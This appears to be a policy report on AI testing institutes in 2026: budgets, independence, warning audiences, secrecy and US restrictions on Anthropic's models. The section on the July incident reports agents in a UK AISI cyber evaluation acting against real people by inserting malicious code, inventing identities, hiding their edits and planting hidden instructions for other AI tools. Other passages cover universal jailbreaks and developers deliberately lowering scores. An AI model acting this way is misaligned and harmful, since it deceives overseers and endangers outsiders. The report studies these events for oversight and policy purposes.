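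FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, described the same difficulty at a House hearing in July 2026. He wants experts to come for temporary "tours of duty." Short stays make it easier to hire people who wouldn't give up an industry career, but the institution loses experience each time one of them leaves. This is especially a problem for forecasting, which depends on comparing results over several years.

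If each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including pension and office costs, an annual budget of $10 million would pay for 25 specialists and leave nothing for computers. A budget of $80 million would pay for 100 specialists and leave $40 million for everything else.

Computing costs less than staff for most tests. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, 122 runs would cost about $20,500. A hundred such exercises a year would cost about $2 million, which is 2.5% of an $80 million institute's budget but 20% of a $10 million one. Running a model from its weights on government computers costs more.

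Tests that draw on secret intelligence also need classified laboratories and staff with security clearance. Vetting takes time and rules out some foreign researchers, so a body that requires it for every post will have fewer candidates to choose from.

### Britain and the United States compared

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies that UK AISI gets about $80 million a year. The American figure leaves out experts whom other agencies lend to CAISI and whatever the NSA spends on testing, so the two governments' spending differs by less than the budgets of CAISI and UK AISI do.

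The gap between the bodies is likely to grow. On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is roughly $160 million, or two years of the present budget, but the report gives no spending period. Spread over four years, it would raise annual funding by about half. The government also announced £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

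In the United States, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI $20 million a year. He thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. His figure is close to the $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends and to what Britain already spends, so $20 million would probably be too little.

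Neither body has a strong legal position. UK AISI can't compel a company to share a model, and changing that would take legislation. CAISI exists because the executive branch set it up, and officials have renamed it twice. ABC News confirms the second change, which makes its initials CAISSI. Obernolte's bill would put the centre into law, and the House science committee approved it in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed frontier model safety among the subjects on which the incoming Congress might legislate. Any bill that hasn't passed when that Congress meets in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it.

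| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, by its own count | Very small, with recent departures; no current public headcount |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Possible new money | £120 million, announced in October 2026 | $20 million a year under a House bill |
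| Legal standing | Part of a ministry, with no power to compel access | Part of an agency, with a bill pending to put it into law |
| Leadership in late 2026 | A chief executive | An acting director who also runs NIST |

### Three places to house the work

A science ministry is used to hiring researchers and letting them publish, and its minister can take a finding straight to the Cabinet. But it usually also wants AI companies to invest in the country. A minister who is negotiating with a developer over a new data centre may not welcome a report that the developer's latest model is dangerous.

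A standards agency such as NIST has long experience of measurement and of writing methods that competing companies will accept, but is less used to secret threats and urgent decisions. When the Commerce Department redefined CAISI's role in June 2025, it told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations and to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. That arrangement depends on these larger agencies wanting to cooperate with CAISI.

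Intelligence agencies such as the NSA already have cleared staff, secure computers and people whose job is to break into networks. The NSA also has a role under Executive Order 14409 in deciding which models are covered. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The main objection to the NSA's role is that the agency both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. UK AISI also designs and marks its own tests, but it publishes many of its methods, so outsiders can notice mistakes such as a badly configured router or an unrealistic network. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so a similar mistake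 could delay a developer by weeks or let a dangerous model pass without anyone outside finding out why.

The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict work for others, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order contains none.

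Such assessors would be more independent of industry than of government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would also choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. They could still catch technical errors, which is most of what the Federation asks of them, but they might be slow to criticise the department publicly. Their reviews would also take up part of a testing period of at most 30 days. It may be more practical for them to check the benchmark once or twice a year and re-run a sample of past tests.

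Leicht, in *Locked Down*, worries more that intelligence agencies could gain power over time. Once the important information is classified, he argues, they can claim that only they are competent to act on it, and Congress and the public can't check the claim. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, and hopes independent evaluators will become better at testing than the NSA.

Representative Josh Gottheimer takes nearly the opposite view. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his argument that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill, introduced on 10 November with a Republican co-sponsor, would require developers to give the NSA covered models before release. The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would cover whether a model could help with hacking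 or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Gottheimer is right about clearances, but an outside team could run most of the tests described publicly so far without them. His bill would also give the NSA work outside its main expertise in signals and computer networks. The NSA would have to borrow biologists and chemists from other agencies, much as CAISI now borrows threat experts. Splitting the work between two bodies seems more sensible than giving it all to one. An intelligence agency could describe the threats and run the tests that require secret information, while a civilian body ran the rest and published a summary. UK AISI already works in roughly this way with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency.

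### Independence from the companies

A testing body that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It may choose milder words in a report, or give a company more time to respond than it would give anyone else. UK AISI also has research partnerships with companies whose models it tests. It says it agreed new ones with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. These partnerships give researchers knowledge they couldn't get otherwise, but also give the institute more to lose from a dispute.

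The institute's published record offers some reassurance about its independence. In August 2026 it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the source of nearly all the harmful behaviour in a serious incident. A month later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, giving a reason unrelated to that finding. Still, a body with a legal right to test models wouldn't have to wonder whether a developer had denied it access because of a critical report.

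Staff move between developers and testers because few other employers teach the necessary skills. The British institute recruited leaders from DeepMind in its first months, and Kratsios's tours of duty would make such moves more common. Former employees know how a company trains and tests its models, so they can ask better questions, but they may also own its shares, share its assumptions or hope to return. Testers can reduce these conflicts by selling their shares, staying out of evaluations of a recent employer and waiting some months before joining a company they have assessed. A complete ban on hiring from industry would leave the government with few people able to do the job.

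Free use of a model, often given as credits, can also make an evaluator dependent on a developer, though less obviously. Evaluators need some free access because an unreleased model has no price. But if a small institute relies on $2 million of free computing a year, the developer could weaken its testing programme by cutting that support, without refusing access to any model. The institute could publish what it receives and keep enough money to pay for its most important tests.

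Private auditors face a stronger version of the problem when the developer pays them, because reporting bad results could lose them their next contract. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argued that safety claims for AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. This is overstated, since the British and American governments also run tests. The clearinghouse it proposes would accredit evaluators and provide funding, which would let private testers report bad results without that risk.

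### Independence from politicians

CAISI has had less protection from politics than from companies. In April 2026 it lost its new director, Collin Burns, within days of hiring him. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. The administration was in conflict with Anthropic at the time. Barring Burns from testing Anthropic's models would have dealt with a conflict of interest, so his removal looks at least partly political.

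His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked companies weeks earlier to withhold models from UK AISI. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, according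 to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might now soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being near the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because officials close to a president get their warnings read sooner but also learn which ones he doesn't want.

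More worryingly, CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. Members of Congress began asking why in August, before the October move, though The Information reports that Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage the centre since the spring. CAISI may have stopped because more of its work is classified or because someone preferred not to release the results, and outsiders can't tell which. According to NIST, it still publishes guidance, including practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

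A law could give the director a fixed term, require the government to explain any dismissal, and require the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation. UK AISI has no such protections either. It has been more stable mostly because successive British governments have wanted it to be, and a future minister could change that quickly.

### When the testers' own agents attacked outsiders

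On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a routine cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

The institute had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

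In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to find. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file only in an isolated environment. The institute acknowledges that in several cases only human caution stopped the agents from succeeding.

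Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 (3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

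The institute contributed to this by giving the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, switching off the developers' filters, and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when the instructions were correct. The institute can't yet tell when an agent understood that its targets were real.

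The institute's report describes its own mistakes at length, including its failure to reconsider open internet access as models improved. This is hard to reconcile with the view of some commentators who, according to Pinsent Masons, suspected a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. The institute also planned an outside review by METR, which is useful because an organisation investigating itself may overlook its most embarrassing errors.

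Stronger isolation would not have prevented the incident, because the agents didn't break out of their isolated machines. The institute is instead limiting internet access, building monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checking that tasks have a permitted solution. A test facility could also keep copies of common tools on a local server so agents don't need the internet to fetch them. It should also stop agents from leaving messages for each other, both for safety and because shared accounts make the success rate of supposedly separate runs misleading.

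These controls make tests less realistic, since a real attacker has the internet. Zero Energy shows that evaluators can learn a great deal without internet access, but they may miss abilities that depend on searching for information or deceiving people. A simulated internet would be safer than a live one and more realistic than none, but it takes skilled engineers to build. Safe facilities are therefore a large part of the cost of testing. A centre with $10 million a year would struggle to pay for both these facilities and enough staff to run the tests.

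### Sharing the work between countries

The network of national institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lets governments divide some of this work. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue their work toward agreement on good testing practice. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Singapore's institute led tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, while UK AISI led the cyber tests. The exercise was meant to find problems with the methods rather than to rank models. Institutes that test in the same way can use each other's results without repeating the tests.

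The network's shared methods don't give members access to developers' unreleased models, so countries also make separate agreements. UK AISI agreed in May to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and on 30 June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like UK AISI. Most of these countries can offer a frontier developer little besides a market in return for early access.

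A country without frontier developers can still do useful work alone, because it can download and test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It doesn't have to build all its own tools, because UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use. A thousand attempts would cost $280 at the $0.28 per task that UK AISI recorded for DeepSeek V4-Pro on easier hacking tasks.

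Such a country should probably concentrate on questions that larger institutes won't answer for it. It could check whether a model's safeguards work in the country's own language, or whether a model can break into the software that its hospitals and tax offices use. Even a team of ten people with good links to the national cyber agency could be worth funding for those tests.

A smaller country gets little warning from testing open-weight models, because attackers can download them on the same day as its testers. For earlier warning, it needs the results that UK AISI and others publish on closed models, which currently come several months before open-weight models catch up. If those institutes stop publishing, as CAISI has, smaller countries will lose most of that time.

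## Who receives the warning: officials, companies and the public

When testers find a dangerous ability in a model, they have to decide whom to tell, in what order and how much. The developer can repair the model's safeguards, and ministers can spend money or change the law. Network operators and health agencies can protect likely targets, while members of the public can take small precautions and press the others to act. A single document would not suit all these groups, because the details a developer needs to fix a model could also help someone misuse it.

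### What each audience needs

| Audience | What it needs to know | How soon | How much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model did, and how testers got past its safeguards | Within days, and before release if possible | Prompts and full records of the test, except secret intelligence |
| Ministers | What could happen, how likely it is, how long they have and what they can decide | As soon as testers have checked the result | A few pages that state the uncertainty |
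| Defenders of networks or public health | Which attacks have become easier, and what to protect first | Before attackers get the ability | Technical advice, without a recipe for the attack |
| Public | Whether the danger affects them, and what they can do | After developers and defenders have had a chance to act, or at once if attackers already have the ability | A plain summary, with enough evidence for outsiders to judge it |

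The developer should usually hear first, because nobody else can change a closed model. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, describes tests of safeguards. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They could still get past every system's safeguards. Officials and customers can use these findings, but a developer needs the jailbreak itself to block it.

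A company that sees a warning first can also lobby for milder wording. Testers could give the company a few days to correct factual errors, then publish any remaining disagreement.

Ministers need less technical detail and more help judging what the results mean. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which helps keep the testers out of politics. But ministers must then work out for themselves what an eight-month doubling time means for a hospital's equipment budget. Testers could set out the options and how long each would take, and leave the choice to the minister.

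It is harder to warn the people who protect public health than those who protect computer networks. The department also announced that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Health officials would need to know which work to decide which materials to control or which treatments to stock, but publishing that detail would show an attacker where a model is most helpful. Cybersecurity advice can go to thousands of companies with less risk, because most of it protects against any intruder.

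The public mostly needs advice it can follow without understanding a test. In the week of the British warnings, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. A second account costs little and would help in a bank outage from any cause. But people also vote and pay taxes, so they need some of the evidence too.

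### From a British test to public advice

UK AISI finished its November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on the 13th, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its warning 18 days later, on 1 December. Officials may have spent part of that time checking the results or warning critical operators privately.

Besides rapid patching, Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to:

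- take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there
- know which systems are connected and who is responsible for each
- watch continuously for intruders and respond quickly
- be able to isolate and restore a compromised system while critical services keep running
- use passkeys (which replace passwords with a key stored on a device), protect administrators' accounts, test backups and rehearse for incidents.

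Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but it had become more urgent for organisations to follow it and check that they had. The advice therefore depends very little on the exact test score, and an organisation that has ignored it for years might ignore it again. A small hospital with two IT staff can't do everything at once, so it would benefit from knowing what to do first.

If UK AISI repeated Zero Energy with the Windows protection for stored credentials switched on, defenders would learn how much that setting helps.

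In November the NCSC had given a broader warning that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the country best equipped to carry one out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). A capability test can't show which country might attack, so this kind of warning also needs intelligence. A water company can use two years' notice to replace old control systems, while the December advice is mainly for people who can change something this week.

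Other bodies can pass a warning on to their own sectors. In late November the Bank of England flagged the risks of frontier AI, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation in testing new models. The Record reported that he had already warned of systemic cyber risks in April, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The ministers' letter to business leaders that month cited UK AISI's evaluation of the model, and Kendall and Jarvis explained the result in terms a company director could use. They wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI was beginning to do work that used to require their expertise.

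### The letter to the Prime Minister

UK AISI's letter of 29 November dealt with a less familiar danger and had one main reader. The institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the four-page letter, according to the AI Security Institute. They judged that AI capabilities could outpace human control, and found "no reliable evidence" that the tools for keeping control "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", The Straits Times reports. They added that several authorities and AI companies had warned that the technology may already be crossing safety thresholds, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which cites Politico.

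According to the same report, signs that AI is improving itself without human involvement may appear only once the process has begun. If so, a prime minister who waits for confirmation will have no lead time, which is a reason to act on an uncertain judgement.

But this also makes the judgement hard to check, because an absence of signs could mean either that the danger is distant or that the signs are late. Burnham could ask the institute what it would expect to see over the next six months if it were wrong, such as AI-led research projects that repeatedly need people to step in. The passages in these press accounts contain an assessment of the danger but no request for a particular decision.

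According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. It appeared on the afternoon of 30 November, the day he spoke to Parliament's Liaison Committee, so members of Parliament and the press could compare his remarks with what the testers had told him. Publication also made the letter part of his campaign for an international agreement on AI, one of whose four principles is that governments and the public should hear about the risks. A prime minister with different aims might have kept the letter private.

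The institute had published the cyber doubling times behind Burnham's speech months earlier, so he could have acted on them sooner. The Week cites the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought Burnham became "truly exercised" only after the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham believed AI tools had enabled. Nobody can tell how much the letter would have achieved without the attack, but a short letter to a named minister is harder to overlook than a long report written for everyone.

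### What the United States keeps secret

On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary testing framework required by Executive Order 14409. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports an official saying that the work was done by its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House did not release the framework or its testing metrics, or say when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished ten weeks later, and Conner listed who has access to it among the open questions.

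The government has good reasons to keep test questions secret, but much weaker ones to hide the testing procedure. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing which companies the framework covers, who sees the results or how a developer can dispute them. A hospital or a member of Congress could use that information to tell whether anyone had tested a new model, and whether to expect a warning.

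The American system warns defenders mainly by giving trusted partners early access to the model, which is far more useful to them than general advice. If a partner makes software that others use, its customers benefit when they install the fixes. But organisations without early access can't use the model to search their own systems, and without a public report they may not know they have anything to prepare for.

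CAISI used to fill some of this gap by publishing evaluations, but it had stopped by the summer of 2026. In its June *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Office of Senator Budd supported letting CAISI and the NSA work together, but also valued CAISI for helping outside researchers and companies monitor frontier AI. CAISI can still help some of them through private research projects, but everyone else depends on what it publishes.

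The assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI published on 23 July looks like an exception. The arguments for secrecy were unusually weak. Moonshot, the Chinese developer, had already launched the model and was about to let anyone download it, so it had few commercial secrets left to protect, and attackers would soon be able to test the model themselves. CAISI's British partner also tends to publish. The assessment is therefore compatible with a policy of silence about American companies' unreleased models, although one publication can't establish what the policy is.

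If CAISI reported only on Chinese models, readers might wrongly conclude that those models were the main danger, even if every report was accurate. The Kimi K3 assessment avoided this by including the leading American models, which did better.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing test results may help attackers. A score alone tells them little beyond which model is worth getting, but the testers' prompts and software could save them weeks of work. Results from tests without safeguards may also encourage people to steal a model or look for a jailbreak, because those results show how much ability the safeguards block.

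This argument is much weaker once a model is on sale. A well-funded criminal group can then run its own tests but a small hospital can't, so withholding the main result may harm defenders more than attackers.

Secrecy also protects the tests. For example, a model might solve 40% of a set of tasks. If half of the tasks become public and the developer trains the model until it solves all of those, its score rises to 70% with no improvement on unfamiliar tasks. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet. A developer could also lower its model's score deliberately. Under Executive Order 14409 a high score brings extra scrutiny, so a company might train its model to fail or refuse the known tasks. The classified benchmark makes this harder.

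Commercial confidentiality matters most where developers give access voluntarily. A report on an unreleased model could show competitors its launch date or a weakness, and a developer unhappy with one report might not share its next model. A legal duty to give access would reduce this problem. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. But a developer could respond by keeping its newest model out of Britain, and UK AISI might then learn less than it does now.

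Published warnings can also mislead people who read only the headline. In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier and others cautioned that early claims about Mythos Preview might overstate the immediate threat, according to The Record. He noted that similar warnings had come with earlier AI tools. The November results make the longer-term danger look greater than it did in April, but they don't show that he was wrong about the immediate threat. His objection supports careful publication more than silence, because companies will advertise their models' abilities whether or not governments publish anything.

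### The case for publication

Publishing the details of a test lets outsiders find mistakes that the testers missed and judge whether the result applies to them. Because UK AISI published the flaws in Zero Energy, a company with better password protection and a security team on duty can take those differences into account. If the institute had announced only that AI could now break into a well-secured network, the company would have had to accept or reject the claim without being able to check it.

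Legislators also need public results so that they don't have to depend on selective reporting. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that in September 2026, ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties urged its leaders to take up AI legislation. They pointed out that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had broken into Hugging Face, and argued that Congress "cannot rely on" companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents". A government that chooses which of its own results to release creates a similar problem.

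The same incident led a British parliamentary committee to ask the government, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, what reporting rules applied, whether they were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The committee could ask these questions because the incident was public. If a test had revealed the same danger and officials had kept it secret, the committee would not have known to ask.

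Publication also makes a result harder to suppress or ignore. A minister who ignores a private briefing may never have to explain why, and testers who report bad news privately have little protection if the minister resents it. These risks are probably the strongest reason not to let ministers alone decide whether to publish. A rule that testers publish by default would require anyone who wants a delay to give a written reason.

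### Publishing part of a result

Governments can delay publication until the developer and defenders have had time to act, but the delay has to be shorter than the time attackers need to get the same ability. If a government waited 90 days after a model's release, organisations that rely on public reports would have about one month left if open-weight models caught up in four months, and about four months if they caught up in seven. A limit of two or three weeks seems more reasonable for cyber results, with possible extensions for specific flaws that a software maker is still fixing. Biological results may justify a much longer delay, or permanent secrecy for some details, because nobody can quickly fix a biological vulnerability.

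Testers can also publish results without methods. They could name the model and give the number of runs, the success rate, the computing budget and any known faults in the test, while withholding the prompts, tools and route to the target. Outsiders could then check whether the numbers support the conclusion, but not whether the tasks were realistic. To make up for this, testers could release old tasks once they are too easy for current models to be useful as tests. Other researchers could check those tasks for errors and judge how well the institute designs its tests.

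When a test result has to stay secret, testers could still publish a cryptographic hash of their report, a short code computed from the file that reveals nothing useful about its contents. The public would then know that a result existed. If anyone changed the report, the code would no longer match, so the public could later confirm that officials had released the original version. But the code would not force officials to release the report, so the method works best with a fixed publication date.

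Private briefings give legislators information that can't safely be public. In the 2025 *Letter AI Security Institute*, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to keep both Houses of Parliament updated on UK AISI's work. But in a letter on the UK Parliament website, a parliamentary committee complained that the institute left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months in the summer of 2026, then offered a date when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, not an urgent security briefing. The delay still shows why legislators need regular briefings, perhaps every three months, and the right to an extra meeting after a serious result.

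Confidential briefings also have drawbacks. Members of Parliament can't use what they learn in a debate or explain to voters why they changed their minds. The government can claim that Parliament was informed when only a few members were, and those few may lack staff who can tell whether the testers are right.

Outside experts with security clearance could check the technical quality of the government's testing. They would see the tasks and full records, and could publish a short statement saying whether they agree with the testers' conclusion. They must be free to disagree in public, because if the agency under review can classify their verdict, the public learns no more than it would without them.

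## What a government does after a warning

After a warning, a government can do anything from emailing network operators to ordering a model off the market. Stronger responses can give defenders more time, but they do more damage if the warning is wrong, and few governments have clear legal powers to use them. The United States tried most of this range between April and July 2026, largely before it had written rules for doing so.

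### The responses, from mildest to strongest

| Response | Legal power | Time needed | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders | None | Days or weeks | Britain's public warning of 1 December, 18 days after the tests ended |
| Patch flaws | None if owners act on their own; a statute to make them act | Hours for an urgent patch, a year or more to replace old systems | The US vulnerability clearinghouse |
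| Give trusted partners early access | The developer's consent | Usually weeks before public release | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Ask for a delay | None, so the developer may refuse | A day or so to ask; 13 days of limited release in practice | GPT-5.6 |
| Restrict access | Export-control law in the US, though lawyers dispute it | Hours | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Forbid or reverse a release | A statute | Years to pass one, then probably weeks to apply it | No formal ban so far |

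Warnings, patches and early access make targets harder to attack, while delays, restrictions and bans slow the spread of the ability to attack them. A government usually needs some of both. If it delays a model by a month and no hospital patches anything in that time, the attacks start a month later. Restricting a model also takes a tool away from defenders, and it comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

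UK AISI can't block a release, and Congress has passed no law specifically to let the US government do so. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. It would mostly use this power on models already on the European market, after customers had gained access to the capability that prompted the warning.

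### Mythos, trusted partners and the clearinghouse

The first restriction of 2026 came from a developer, Anthropic. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it withheld the model from general release because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Glasswing programme first gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Anthropic then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

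Foreign governments and businesses wanted the model too, since they had flaws of their own to fix. Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post account that Herrera and Nolan cite, one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked.

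Each new partner can protect more systems, but it also adds a place where someone could steal or misuse access. The government and the developer therefore both need to know beforehand the criteria for choosing partners, such as what a partner operates, who owns it and how it protects its accounts. In this case, the administration and Anthropic seem to have discovered their disagreement only after the list of partners had grown, and the Post reported that the disagreement damaged trust between them.

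Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June in response to Mythos, made early access for trusted partners official policy. It also set up an interagency clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Such a body could help because a capable model can find flaws faster than software makers fix them, so someone has to decide which are urgent and contact the right owner. Little is public about how the clearinghouse has worked. Anthropic promised on 30 June to take part and to give officials its threat reports before publishing them.

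### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

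SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's team for attacking safeguards, announced on launch day that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours of testing, the team could get harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5, and its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else, Herrera and Nolan report. Officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

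Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of the next day. An administration official said his colleagues spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true, because officials may have spent hours making a request that the company did not recognise as an ultimatum.

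The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

### How strong the evidence was

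Amazon's report was fairly weak evidence of a new danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all the models it tried could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

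Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but officials had the report and could have run the same comparison themselves. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask.

The administration's case was stronger than the flawed Amazon report suggests. An official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. This suggests officials worried less about what Amazon had extracted from Fable 5 than about what a better jailbreak might extract from the same underlying model. UK AISI's partial success supports that worry more directly than Amazon's report does. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether that result influenced the order, and The Wall Street Journal attributed the government's alarm to Amazon.

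Other concerns probably mattered too. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Post. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that officials were worried about unauthorised Chinese access. Gizmodo notes that Lutnick's letter contained nothing about cybersecurity or Jassy's call, so Anthropic had to guess what to fix.

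### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the restriction, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first, which makes sense if officials trusted the chosen users more than they trusted Fable's filters.

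Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary programmers.

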